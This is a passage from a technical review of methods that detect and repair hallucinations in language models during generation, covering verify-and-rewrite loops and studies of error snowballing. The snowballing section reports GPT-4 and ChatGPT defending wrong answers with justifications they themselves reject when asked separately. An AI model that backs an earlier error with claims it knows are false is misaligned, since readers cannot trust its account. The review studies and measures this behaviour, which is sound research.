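The bonus is 0.3 if δ lies between 0.5 and 3, and zero otherwise. Suppose "Finland" has a probability of 50% and a δ of 5, and "Estonia" has a probability of 20% and a δ of 2. The penalty reduces the weight of "Finland" to 0.18 and the bonus raises that of "Estonia" to 0.27, so "Estonia" is chosen.

This treats heavy reliance on the fact-recalling layers as a warning, although correct answers rely on them too. In correct answers, δ averaged almost 10 points higher for factual words than for function words, so the typical true name is far above the penalty threshold of 3. The harm seems limited, perhaps because rival names get similar penalties. When the model already ranked the right token first, it stayed first in 98% to nearly 100% of cases.

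The benefits are uneven. The factual precision of biographies rose from 47.1% to 67.2% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 47.0% to 47.9% for Mistral and from 40.7% to 40.8% for Qwen. The signal may account for little of even the Llama gain. In a trial with 100 samples, the same search with no penalty or bonus scored 57.8%, and the full method scored 61.6%. On TruthfulQA, Llama's combined score for truth and informativeness rose from 44.4% to 48.5% entirely because its answers were more informative, while the share of truthful answers fell from 62.9% to 62.0%.

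Ryu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not distinguish between a model that has learned the right word but ranks it second and one that has not learned it. In the latter case, the penalty may just replace one wrong name with another.

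## The case for checking and rewriting each sentence

A detector that scores single words may have to judge "1953" before the model has written what happened in that year. A sentence is usually the smallest piece of text that makes a complete claim, so it is also the smallest piece that a system can look up. For example, "Rick Mahler was born in 1953" is a much more useful search query than "born in 19".

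Checking and correcting each sentence as it is written also gives the model a more accurate text to continue from. Suppose a biography gives the wrong birthplace and goes on to describe a childhood there. An editor working on the finished text can correct the birthplace, but the invented childhood remains and no longer fits. If the system corrects the birthplace before the model continues, the model may never invent the childhood.

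The drawback is that the reader waits for a whole sentence and its check, instead of a few tokens.

### The original loop

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, gave the method the form that later systems still follow:

1. The model writes one sentence.
2. The same model lists the sentence's key concepts, such as names, dates, places and occupations. An average sentence had 19 words and about three concepts.
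3. Each concept gets a score, which is the probability of its least likely token.
4. Starting with the lowest-scoring concept, the model writes a yes-or-no question that tests it. A web search supplies passages, and the model answers the question from them.
5. As soon as one concept fails, the system stops checking and has the model rewrite the sentence on the basis of the passages.
6. The sentence joins the text, and the model writes the next one.

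Taking the minimum token probability serves the same purpose as taking the highest token score in the entity probe. If a model is unsure who the president is, it may give "Joe" a probability of 0.3 and then give "Biden" 0.99, because that surname so often follows. The average of about 0.65 would look fairly safe, while the minimum of 0.3 reflects the model's uncertainty.

Even the minimum is a weak signal. When Varshney and colleagues used it to rank sentences by how likely they were to be false, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.623 counting only the concepts' tokens and 0.568 counting every token. Random guessing would score about 0.475, the share of sentences that were false. The loop therefore uses the score only to choose which concepts to look up, and it passes or fails each one based on the search results. If a model's probabilities aren't available, the system can check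 every concept instead.

### One sentence, step by step

Varshney and colleagues illustrate the loop with an article about Rick Mahler. The model's opening sentence describes him as a Major League Baseball pitcher born in 1953 in Jupiter, Florida. From this sentence the model extracts the concepts "Major League Baseball", "pitcher", "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida".

The model checks the year and the place. It writes the question "Was Rick Mahler born in 1953?" and answers yes based on the search results. It then asks whether he was born in Jupiter, Florida, and answers no. The model changes the birthplace to Austin, Texas, and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. When it begins the next sentence, its context contains Austin instead of Jupiter.

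Mahler died in Jupiter, so an article about him could easily mention the town. A rule that only checks whether a word appears in the source, like the number check in LettucePrevent, would then miss the error. The question exposes the error because it is about the relation between the man and the town.

Repairs don't always go this well. In many of the failures that Varshney and colleagues examined, the model corrected one error and left another. In one case, it originally wrote that Matthew Aylmer, a British naval officer, joined the Royal Navy in 1790 and served in the French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars. The repair correctly changed the date to 1678 but kept the wars, so he appeared to have served for more than a century. Stopping the check at the first failed concept may contribute to this, because the model then rewrites the sentence without evidence on the remaining concepts.

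In another case, the model had described Harry S. Kennedy as the 35th president of the United States, and the repair replaced him with John F. Kennedy. The new sentence was true, but the article was supposed to be about Harry S. Kennedy.

### How much the loop repaired

The main test used GPT-3.5 (the version called text-davinci-003), which wrote about 150 topics. The researchers checked the first five sentences on each topic by hand and found that 47.5% contained a hallucination. They then measured detection and repair separately, checking every concept regardless of its score:

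| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| False concepts that raised an alarm | 87.7% |
| False sentences that raised an alarm | 86.0% |
| True sentences that raised an alarm | 48.0% |
| Correctly flagged sentences that became true after repair | 57.6% |
| Wrongly flagged sentences that became false after repair | 3.1% |

The model unnecessarily rewrote nearly half of the true sentences, but with the evidence at hand, it usually wrote something true again. The abstract's claim that repair introduces no new hallucinations is slightly too strong, since about one in 33 of these rewrites introduced one.

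The complete loop, which corrected each sentence before the model wrote the next, cut the share of false sentences from 47.5% to 14.5%. The separate results for detection and repair imply a smaller drop, to roughly 25%. Of every 100 sentences, 47.5 would be false. The detector would flag about 41 of those, and repair would fix about 23.5 but make just under one true sentence false.

The extra ten points fit the idea that correcting a sentence improves the ones after it. But the repaired sentences also add facts from the search results to the context, so the model may have done better just because it had more true information to work with. Varshney and colleagues also mention the option of leaving the retrieved passages in the prompt for the next sentence. A run with the same passages in the prompt but no repairs would help separate these explanations.

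A smaller test comes closer to that comparison. It used 50 questions that require combining several facts, such as the city where the company founded by a certain person has its headquarters. GPT-3.5 got 54% wrong by itself, 38% wrong with search results in the prompt, and 26% wrong when the loop checked each step of the answer. The loop got only six fewer questions wrong than plain search, and it also ran a separate search for each doubtful step, so the test can't show how much the repairs contributed.

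The loop also worked with another model, Vicuna-13B, reducing false sentences from 56% to 18% on ten topics. Varshney and colleagues then applied it to users' questions. They collected 50 questions with false premises that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly, such as why Mars has three moons. The model answered 76% of them correctly after the loop corrected the questions, compared with 24% when it received the original questions and search results.

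### Ever: separating "false" from "no evidence"

A yes-or-no check treats claims that the evidence contradicts the same as claims it doesn't mention. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) separates the two. In its example, a sentence about the gymnast Shin Jea-hwan says that travelling circus performers raised him. No article is likely to say that they didn't, so a system that rejected only contradicted claims would let this one pass.

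Ever begins as the earlier loop does. The model writes a sentence and lists its factual concepts, leaving out the main subject and anything subjective. It turns each concept into a yes-or-no question that names the person in full, because a search for "Was he born in 1998?" would be useless. The system can check all the concepts at the same time. For each one, the model explains its reasoning and then chooses a label:

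| Label | Meaning | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| True | The evidence supports the concept | Keeps it |
| False | The evidence contradicts the concept | Revises the wrong detail to match the evidence |
| Not Enough Information | The evidence neither supports nor contradicts it | Has the model rewrite the whole sentence, with a note on the problem and the evidence as a reference |

The system then checks the new sentence, which the loop of Varshney and colleagues does not do. If a contradiction remains, the system can run another round. If part of the sentence still lacks evidence, the system abstains when answering a short question, but in a long text it keeps the sentence and adds a "not sure" flag.

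The flag means the search found nothing decisive, not that the claim is probably false. Kang and colleagues examined 300 concepts labeled Not Enough Information. In 65% of cases, the evidence did not address the point. Another 15% required an inference from the evidence, such as whether a boxer's rankings make him one of the most dominant champions in his weight class. A further 9% were matters of opinion. In the remaining 11%, the evidence did settle the question and the label was wrong. A reader who sees "not sure" beside a sentence can't tell which of these applies.

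### Ever on short questions

Kang and colleagues tested abstention with GPT-3.5 Turbo on TriviaQA. They compared Ever with plain answers and with answers given under an instruction to reply "I don't know" when the model was unsure or the documents held no answer. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Method | Attempt rate | Conditional accuracy | Correct per 1,000 questions | Wrong per 1,000 questions |
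|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer from memory | 100% | 76.7% | 767 | 233 |
| Memory, with instruction to abstain | 88.3% | 80.4% | 710 | 173 |
| Memory, then Ever with the dataset's documents | 97.0% | 83.4% | 809 | 161 |
| Dataset's documents in the prompt | 100% | 71.3% | 713 | 287 |
| Same, with instruction to abstain | 85.3% | 79.2% | 676 | 177 |
| Same, then Ever | 94.7% | 82.3% | 779 | 168 |
| Google results in the prompt | 100% | 79.0% | 790 | 210 |
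| Same, with instruction to abstain | 90.0% | 81.3% | 732 | 168 |
| Same, then Ever | 96.0% | 84.9% | 815 | 145 |

Ever raised the number of correct answers in all three settings, which abstention alone cannot do, and it abstained on only 3% to 5% of the questions. Halting at the entity probe's alarms removed more errors but lost about half or more of the correct answers. Ever loses few correct answers because it searches for the right answer before abstaining.

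Ever's advantage over the simple instruction lies almost entirely in those extra correct answers, 83 to 103 per 1,000. It gave only 9 to 23 fewer wrong answers per 1,000. Kang and colleagues make the gap in wrong answers look wider with a second measure, the share of questions answered correctly or declined. With documents in the prompt, they report that Ever leads the instruction by about 6 points. Applying their own formula to their accuracy and abstention figures gives a lead of only 1 to 2 points.

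The first six rows also suggest that documents can help more when used to check an answer than when placed in the prompt. Placing the dataset's five best-matching documents in the prompt lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 71.3%, which Kang and colleagues attribute to irrelevant or misleading text. Having the model answer from memory and then checking that answer against documents from the same source raised accuracy to 83.4%. An irrelevant document can lead a model to a wrong answer when the model has nothing else to rely on, but it does less damage if the checker can label it as not providing enough information.

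The instruction did better on Qampari, whose questions call for a list of answers. Without documents in the prompt, it made the model decline 46% of the questions, but the share of expected answers the model found hardly changed, from 11.6% to 11.4%. The model had evidently declined questions it would have failed anyway. The precision of its lists rose from 16.8% to 33.5%, compared with 26.6% for Ever. With documents in the prompt, precision was nearly equal for the two methods (38.9% and 39.2%), but the model declined 1% of the questions with Ever and 29.5% with the instruction.

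More rounds of checking added almost nothing. When checking included a search for evidence, the factual precision of biographies was 94.5% after one round, 95.2% after three and 93.8% after four. On questions that combine several facts, the share of exact answers rose from 42.3% after one round to 42.6% after four. This is probably because each round uses the same model and much the same evidence, so if the checker wrongly accepts a concept in the first round, it will probably accept it again. Access to evidence mattered far more than extra rounds, since searching improved the biographies much more than having the model check itself from memory.

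### Streaming-VR: a trained verifier and a stronger writer

Ever and its predecessor give one general-purpose model a series of instructions. Later systems divide the work. DRAD (Su, Tang and colleagues, 2024) detects likely hallucinations during generation without a second model and retrieves outside knowledge only to correct them. *Efficient Real-time Refinement of Language Model Text Generation* (Ko, Baek and Hwang, 2025) presents Streaming Verification and Refinement (Streaming-VR), which uses separate models for writing, checking and rewriting.

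With s_t for the newest sentence and ã for the text already checked, the procedure is

new sentence = s_t, if Verifier(ã, s_t) = True
new sentence = Refiner(s_t), if Verifier(ã, s_t) = False

The verifier is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that the researchers trained for this task. It takes the checked text, a separator and the new sentence as input, and returns True or False for the new sentence only. If the result is False, GPT-4o rewrites the sentence using the original question, any documents or examples that came with it, and the checked sentences so far. GPT-4o does no new search, so anything it adds has to come from that input or from its training.

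To train the verifier, Ko and colleagues split reference answers from two question sets into sentences. GPT-4o rephrased sentences to make true examples and inserted plausible falsehoods to make false ones. In the training texts, a false sentence appears only at the end, after true ones, so the verifier learns to rely on everything before the separator. In use, though, it also relies on any error it has already missed, a situation that its training didn't cover. On planted errors, the verifier was right 86.8% of the time for one question set and 81.7% for the other. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to spot.

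The first of these sets, ASQA, consists of ambiguous questions, and a complete answer must cover each reading. The score below comes from a separate model that reads the answer and tries to extract the right response to each specific version of the question. The comparison method waits for the full answer, then has GPT-4o rewrite all of it if the verifier has rejected any sentence.

| Writer | No correction | Full answer rewritten | Rejected sentences rewritten |
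|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, from memory | 20.7 | 29.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, from memory | 23.7 | 29.4 | 29.4 |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| Mistral 7B, with five passages | 31.2 | 33.9 | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with five passages | 31.7 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| GPT-4o, with five passages | 35.0 | 33.9 | 33.9 |

Rewriting sentence by sentence scored within 0.2 points of rewriting the full answer in every row. It produced less new text, so the main benefit is efficiency.

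The experiment could not test the central argument for acting during generation, which is that checking and correcting one sentence leads the model to write a better next one. In this test, the models wrote their full answers before the researchers split them into sentences and passed them through the system one at a time. The corrected text was given to the refiner but could not affect what the models wrote.

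### Why GPT-4o's answers got worse

Both treatments lowered GPT-4o's score by more than 5 points when it answered from memory. Ko and colleagues attribute the drop to over-correction and conclude that having a model refine its own answers may not help and can do harm.

In the table, the corrected answers scored between 29.4 and 29.6 regardless of which model wrote the original from memory. The quality of the result seems to have depended almost entirely on the refiner. GPT-4o did worse as a refiner than when it answered the question directly. The same model filled both roles, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the drop.

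The verifier is probably part of the problem. GPT-4o's answers from memory averaged 100 tokens, and the refiner wrote 62 replacement tokens per answer. If those averages cover the same answers, the verifier rejected well over half of the text, and it seems unlikely that so much of it was false. The verifier had learned to recognize false statements inserted into reference answers, and it may have flagged GPT-4o's ordinary sentences for reasons other than being false.

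Rewriting can also remove content that counts toward the score, and a verifier that looks only for false statements does nothing to prevent this. One ASQA question asks whom Sam marries in *Foyle's War*, a British detective series. The answer is Adam Wainwright, but two actors played him in different seasons, and a complete answer names both. Llama's original answer was badly confused. After sentence-by-sentence correction, it correctly named Wainwright and the broadcaster, but neither actor. It also stated the marriage twice and kept a "However" that no longer contrasted with anything, because the refiner had repaired each sentence in place.

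These figures also show how well the stronger model does alone, a comparison that was missing for Monitoring Decoding. GPT-4o scored 34.8 from memory, higher than any of the corrected answers, and it was also ahead with passages. Someone with access to GPT-4o would therefore get better answers by asking it directly. Ko and colleagues recommend a cheap writer with GPT-4o as refiner because it costs less.

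Cheaper refiners improved the score little or not at all. With Llama-3.1-8B writing from memory, rewriting by GPT-4o raised the score from 23.7 to 29.4, while rewriting by Llama raised it only to 24.3 and rewriting by Mistral left it at 23.7. Replacing the Mistral verifier with a Llama one changed the GPT-4o result by about 1 point.

### Newer loops: smaller edits and stricter checks

Systems from 2026 address several of these weaknesses, including half-repaired sentences like the one that kept Aylmer in the Napoleonic Wars. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) presents a summarizing system that must cite supporting passages for every sentence. A verifier tests whether those passages support the sentence as a whole, then splits the sentence into single facts and tests each one. The second test catches an unsupported clause at the end of an otherwise supported sentence. If either test fails,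 the system looks for a better passage or has the model rewrite the sentence. After a limited number of attempts, it drops the sentence.

Unnecessary rewriting is another weakness. *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, uses a repair prompt that lists the flagged claims and restricts the model to those. The model may correct a claim that the input contradicts, keep one that the input supports and remove one that it can't verify. It may not add new details, or change unflagged claims except to keep the text coherent. These limits should prevent swaps like the one that turned Harry Kennedy into John, but they also rule out some useful repairs. When Varshney and colleagues' model called a retired admiral the founder of a financial firm, the loop replaced the claim with his actual naval command, which this prompt would forbid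 as a new detail.

*RH-RAG* (2026) describes a system that writes long documents and checks each section before adding it to the document. The system splits the section into claims, retrieves five passages for each and computes the share of claims that the passages support. If the share is below 0.8, the system turns the failed claims into new search queries, and a revising model rewrites only the unsupported sentences, for up to three rounds. A section with ten claims can therefore pass with two unsupported, which is more lenient than requiring every sentence to pass. The model writing the section may also have built several sentences on an error before the check begins.

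A model can be trained to do the checking and rewriting itself. *FineRef* (2026) trains a model to write a sentence with citations, reflect on whether the citations are right and correct any that are wrong. The model first learns to do this from examples. Reinforcement learning then rewards accurate reflection, good answers and corrections that improve the text.

A system can also choose its evidence before writing. The 2026 review *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes systems that select short supporting passages for each sentence in advance, so some of the later checking takes less work. But if the selection misses a passage, the model may leave out a true fact. A model that writes first can include the fact and have the system look for evidence afterwards.

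### Inserting a warning instead of overwriting

All of these loops replace the faulty text or delete it. Reasoning models allow another approach because they produce a long reasoning trace before the answer. A system can leave an error in the trace, add a warning after it and let the model correct itself before the reader sees anything.

*SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to security flaws in computer code. The paper first shows that reasoning models draft their code in the trace. For five of the six models studied, more than 73% of the lines in the final code had already appeared there word for word. The system tests each statement in the trace, the equivalent of a sentence in prose, as soon as it is complete. When the model finishes a function or a block of code, the system looks for flaws that only show up across several statements.

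When a rule matches, the system interrupts the model and appends a short note containing the name of the flaw, the flawed code, a suggested fix and a request to keep the program working. The model then continues from its own trace, which now includes the note. The system limits each rule to three warnings to avoid endless interruptions.

Han and colleagues tested two models on tasks for which the models had produced insecure code. Without warnings, fewer than 15% of runs ended in code that was both secure and functional. With warnings in the trace, the figure was between 73% and 98%, depending on the model and the benchmark. When the model instead got the same warning after it had finished and rewrote the whole response, the figure was 67% to 96%. Warnings in the trace did better in all four comparisons, but by at most 6 percentage points.

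Two variations show which parts of the method matter. In one, the system cut the trace back to the last code block boundary before adding the warning. This made no significant difference for one model and gave worse results for the other, including more programs that didn't work. Leaving the error in the context with a warning therefore seems to have worked at least as well as removing it, although rollback assumes that such errors do harm. In the other variation, the warning named the flaw without suggesting a fix, and one model's success rate fell by 20 points.

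The high success rates depend on an unusually good detector, because an AI agent had written its security rules from the two models' own output on the same tasks. When Han and colleagues had rules written from half of the tasks and tested them on the other half, the rules caught only 7% of the flaws. With standard public rules, the share of code that was both secure and functional rose only from 13% to 28% for one model and from 7% to 23% for the other, mainly because most flaws never triggered a warning.

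Factual writing would pose further problems. A model may not draft a biography in its trace, and then the reader gets the first version of any false sentence. A rule also couldn't include a standard fix, as it can for each type of security flaw, because every wrong birthplace needs a different correction.

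## Whether an early error causes later ones

How useful it is to intervene during generation depends partly on whether early errors cause later ones. If they don't, a system can let the model finish and then correct the text, when it has whole sentences to check and more time to search for evidence. But if early errors make later ones more likely, which researchers call snowballing, intervening immediately prevents some of the later errors.

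The systems described so far do not settle whether an early error causes later ones. Streaming-VR's corrections could not influence what the models wrote next, and the extra gain from Varshney and colleagues' loop has more than one possible explanation.

*FActScore* (2023) reports more errors in the later parts of a text for every model tested, and suggests two causes. Models tend to begin with widely known facts, such as nationality and profession, and early errors may also lead to later ones. The pattern alone doesn't show whether early errors cause later ones, so researchers have to change an early statement and see what happens to the rest.

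### Wrong answers and the claims that defend them

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*. They wrote 1,500 yes-or-no questions that are too hard to answer in one step, split equally among three types: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. GPT-4 and ChatGPT began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, before any reasoning. GPT-4 got 83% of the questions wrong and ChatGPT 60%.

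Every wrong answer came with a justification. Asked whether 9677 is prime, GPT-4 said no and added that 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. When asked in a new session only whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications and ChatGPT 67%, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of them. ChatGPT's rejection rate varied from 97% for invented flights to 37% for false factors. The correct reply to the questions about factors and flights was always "no", so a general tendency to answer "no" would inflate these figures.

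The first error almost certainly caused the second here, because the link is partly logical. Once the text says that a prime number isn't prime, any factorization it gives as support must be false. The model can avoid a second error only by withdrawing the first or offering no support for it. A wrong birth year in a biography does not force further errors in this way.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions, so that the models reasoned before answering, cut GPT-4's error rate from 83% to 4% and ChatGPT's from 60% to 9%. When the answer came first, a detector would have had little evidence of the initial error, because it would have had to judge the single word "No". The errors that remained under the new prompt still snowballed. Of GPT-4's 58 remaining wrong answers, 55 contained a false claim that it rejected when asked separately.

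### From one false claim to the next

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in ordinary long answers. Qwen3 models of several sizes answered the expanded LongFact questions from Obeso and colleagues, and Claude labelled each claim using web search. The relative risk is the rate of false claims after a false claim divided by the rate after a true one. The figures below cover only answers with both true and false claims, which leaves out subjects the model knows nothing about.

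| Model | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Relative risk | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 74% | 80% | 1.08 | 6 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48% | 68% | 1.40 | 20 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 39% | 60% | 1.54 | 21 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 29% | 50% | 1.71 | 21 points |

The relative risk grows with model size, and Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models snowball faster. But from 1.7B parameters upward, it grows because the larger models make fewer errors after true claims, while the difference in percentage points hardly changes.

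These figures also give a rough upper limit on what immediate correction could prevent. Assume that each claim depends only on the one before it and that the whole difference is cause and effect. If a is the risk after a true claim and b the risk after a false one, the long-run share of false claims is

a / (a + 1 − b)

For the 8B model, the share of false claims is 0.29 / (0.29 + 0.50), or about 37%. If a system replaced every false claim with a true one before the model continued, 29% of the model's new claims would be false. Immediate correction would therefore prevent about a fifth of the errors. The system would still have to find and repair the other four fifths, which it could also do after the model finished writing. With a detector that catches 70% of false claims, the share would fall to 31% instead of 29%.

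Even this may overstate the effect of early errors, because the relative risk can exceed 1 without any error causing another. Suppose 20% of claims are false in half the answers, which cover familiar subjects, and 60% are false in the other half, which cover obscure ones. Within each answer, the errors fall at random. Across all answers, a claim is false 50% of the time after a false claim and 33% of the time after a true one. The relative risk is 1.5 only because false claims are more common in answers about obscure subjects. Restricting the sample to mixed answers reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The same effect can occur within one answer if the model moves from familiar facts to obscure ones.

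Chakrabarti also found that errors become more frequent toward the end of an answer, and that the relative increase is largest for big models. For Qwen3-32B, the share of false claims rose from about 11% at the start to roughly 28%, an increase of about 153%. For the smallest model, it rose from 63% to roughly 72%, an increase of 14%. Qwen3-32B was still far more accurate throughout, although the paper opens by describing bigger models as less reliable.

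### An intervention with a stronger model

To get beyond correlations, Chakrabarti altered the text while a model was writing it. A larger model from the same family ran alongside and computed its own probability p* for each candidate token x. The disagreement between the two models is

δ(x) = log p(x) − log p*(x)

The system acts when the smaller model gives unusually little probability to the larger model's favorite token. For the next few tokens, it replaces the smaller model's probabilities with

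q(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the average disagreement over the smaller model's candidates. The term with λ makes a token less likely if its disagreement is far from that average in either direction. The constant ν keeps the average unchanged, so the adjustment reduces only the spread of the disagreement, which Chakrabarti calls risk. In the best settings, the target variance was half the original. The model then generated text normally until the next alarm.

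| Model | False claims in the rest of the answer, no intervention | With intervention | Tokens that triggered it, per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.4% | 21.9% | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.6% | 12.8% | 16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.9% | 8.8% | 16 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 60.6% | 39.4% | 30 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 54.4% | 21.6% | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.7% | 11.9% | 29 |

Chakrabarti reports a relative reduction of 35% to 74%. The answers stayed about 255 tokens long and the number of claims changed by less than 10%, so the reduction did not come from shorter answers or fewer claims.

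This is an experiment on causes, not a correction method ready for use. Like Monitoring Decoding, it needs a larger model that could write the answer itself. Chakrabarti also chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and describes those results as an upper bound on what such a method could achieve.

The experiment has a weakness as evidence of snowballing, because the system intervened many times in each answer and may have prevented many later errors directly. The results do not show how many of those errors would have disappeared if the system had corrected only the first one. Increasing the spread did not help the Qwen and OLMo models, which shows that the kind of change matters.

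A second version of the experiment tests more directly whether one error causes the next. Chakrabarti found places where a model had made two false claims in a row and intervened only in the gap between them. This prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims, depending on the model and setting. But he had selected these places because the second claim was false, so almost any change that led the model to write something else could have produced some true claims. The earlier table gives a rough baseline: the claim after a false one was true 32% of the time for the 1.7B model, 40% for the 4B model and 50% for the 8B model. The intervention prevented 21–28%, 50–52% and 33–39% of second errors in those models, respectively. Places with two errors in a row are probably harder than average, so these baselines may be too high. A random change of the same size in the same gap would have been a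 better comparison.

### Weaker signals after the first error

If later errors are harder to detect, that is another reason to act on the first. Chakrabarti used semantic entropy to test whether they are. For each false claim, a small language model classified each of 25 sampled answers to the same question as supporting the claim, contradicting it or doing neither. The entropy is high when the answers are evenly divided among these categories.

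In runs of consecutive false claims, semantic entropy was 28% to 34% lower for the later claims than for the first. The later claims also outnumbered the first ones, 10,900 to 2,858, so a detector that relies on semantic entropy would be weakest on most of the errors.

The drop can occur even if the model has not become more confident. If a model invents a prize and then describes the ceremony, the other sampled answers probably don't mention the ceremony, so they neither support nor contradict it. All 25 judgments then agree, so the entropy is zero. The comparison also covers only false claims, so it does not show how much harder it became to tell them from true ones.

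*Pigeonholing* (2026) offers more direct evidence that errors in the context can increase confidence. Seven models answered multiple-choice science questions after seeing wrong answers in the conversation. Their entropy fell, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a mistake they had just seen. With four options and one earlier mistake, about a third of wrong choices would repeat it by chance, and the share would be higher if the conversation contained several different mistakes.

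### Falsifying the first sentence

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. They kept the first sentence of each biography and made a false version of it with a single error. For example, they changed the date in "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" to July 14, 1943. GPT-4o then continued from each version, and an automatic checker measured factual precision.

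| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

The second sentence got slightly worse, but the text as a whole did not. If snowballing were a major cause of errors in biographies, the last row should show a clear drop.

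The planted error was small, however. The first sentence lost only 14 points of precision, so most of its facts were still true. Harrison Ford's birth date also has little bearing on other facts about him, such as the films he made. Changing his profession would have been a harder test.

Zhao and colleagues also measured how errors cluster in text with no planted errors. They marked each fact as 0 if supported and 1 if not. The correlation was about 0.1 between neighboring facts and close to zero between facts further apart. They call this effect weak and short-lived.

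The correlation of 0.1 can't be compared directly with Chakrabarti's relative risk of 1.71 because the two measures are on different scales. If each claim depends only on the one before, the correlation between neighbors equals the difference in the last column of Chakrabarti's table, which is 0.21 for the 8B model. The correlation of 0.1 can also be converted to a relative risk. About 9% of the facts in GPT-4o's longer biographies were false, so the risk of a false fact would be about 18% after a false one and 8% after a true one, a relative risk of about 2.2. The studies therefore agree more than their conclusions suggest. Errors cluster in both, but the studies disagree about why.

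### Running out of well-known facts

Zhao and colleagues propose facts exhaustion as an alternative explanation. A short biography can be limited to the facts a model produces most reliably, but a longer one has to include less reliable details. In their tests, precision fell from 94.5% for 100-word biographies to 90.5% for 500-word ones.

They first ruled out text length as a cause of the later errors. GPT-4o wrote a section of varying length on a person's early life, then 200 words on the person's career. The career section was 92.5% accurate after about 100 words of preceding text and 92.3% after about 400.

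They then had GPT-4o write either 400 words on a single topic, such as early life, or 200 words on each of two topics. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 points higher with two topics, as one would expect if the model runs out of reliable facts about each. The comparison doesn't fully exclude snowballing, because an early mistake in a longer passage on one topic could affect more related claims. But the falsified first sentence had so little effect that running out of facts seems the better explanation.

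If later errors in a biography occur mainly because the model has run out of facts about the person, correcting the first error will do little for the rest of the text. A shorter answer or a search for more facts would help more.

### When an early error matters

The results are fairly consistent with each other if the effect depends on how much the later text relies on the early claim. A factorization has to agree with the answer it supports, but a list of films can be correct even if the birth date before it is wrong. Many real errors fall between these cases, such as a wrong birthplace that leads to an invented childhood.

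The source of the error also matters. A model that makes a mistake unprompted is often writing about something it knows poorly, so the mistake predicts further ones even if it causes none. A planted error is not evidence that the model knows the subject poorly. GPT-4o surely knows plenty about Harrison Ford, and this knowledge may have kept the later text accurate despite the error planted in the first sentence. The model would have less knowledge to draw on if the subject were obscure. Planted text can also do harm for reasons unrelated to its truth. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) reports that a change of style partway through a model's reasoning can impair recovery as well.

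The decoding rule is a less likely explanation for the different results. Zhao and colleagues always took the most likely token, while Chakrabarti sampled at random. But when Chakrabarti repeated the measurement on 32 questions, always taking the most likely token, the relative risk was still between 1.4 and 2.1.

The number of errors may matter more. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an old error did not automatically count again.

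Accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. This is cleaner evidence of causation than any of the measurements on biographies, because the researchers set the number of errors themselves. Very large models were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but still got worse when it did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text will continue a series of mistakes with another mistake. By that reasoning, a text in which half the claims are false might be more likely to lead to further errors than a biography with one wrong date.

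Reasoning seems to protect models from errors caused by earlier ones. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that the reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Removing the history also helped models that did not reason, but asking them to check their own answers was not enough.

### Deleting an error or labelling it

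Reasoning offers less protection when the model has to engage with the faulty text. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem and a wrong solution, and told them to verify the solution and write a new one. They used problems that good models solve only some of the time. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 52% to 18%, while GPT-5 barely changed, from 88.8% to 88.1%. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%.

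The new solutions also resembled the wrong ones. Cheng and colleagues measured this with a puzzle in which four numbers must be combined to make 24. They represented each solution as a tree of operations and compared solutions by the number of changes needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong attempt were closer to that attempt than solutions written from scratch were.

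Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tests, which favors deleting an error over leaving it in place with a warning. The security warnings that Han and colleagues inserted into reasoning traces worked at least as well without deletion, but they also suggested a specific fix. The one exception in the tests by Cheng and colleagues was MMLU, whose questions depend more on knowledge than on reasoning. That fits the biographies, where a planted error also did little harm.

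### Commitment at the first step

Researchers can also study the effect by changing a model's internal state instead of its text. In *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, Akarlar (2026) gave the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 61 prompts and sampled 20 continuations of each. For 27 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two false continuations. After "The capital of Myanmar is a city called", for example, it sometimes wrote "Naypyidaw" and sometimes "Yangon". The correct and false continuations usually diverged at the first generated token.

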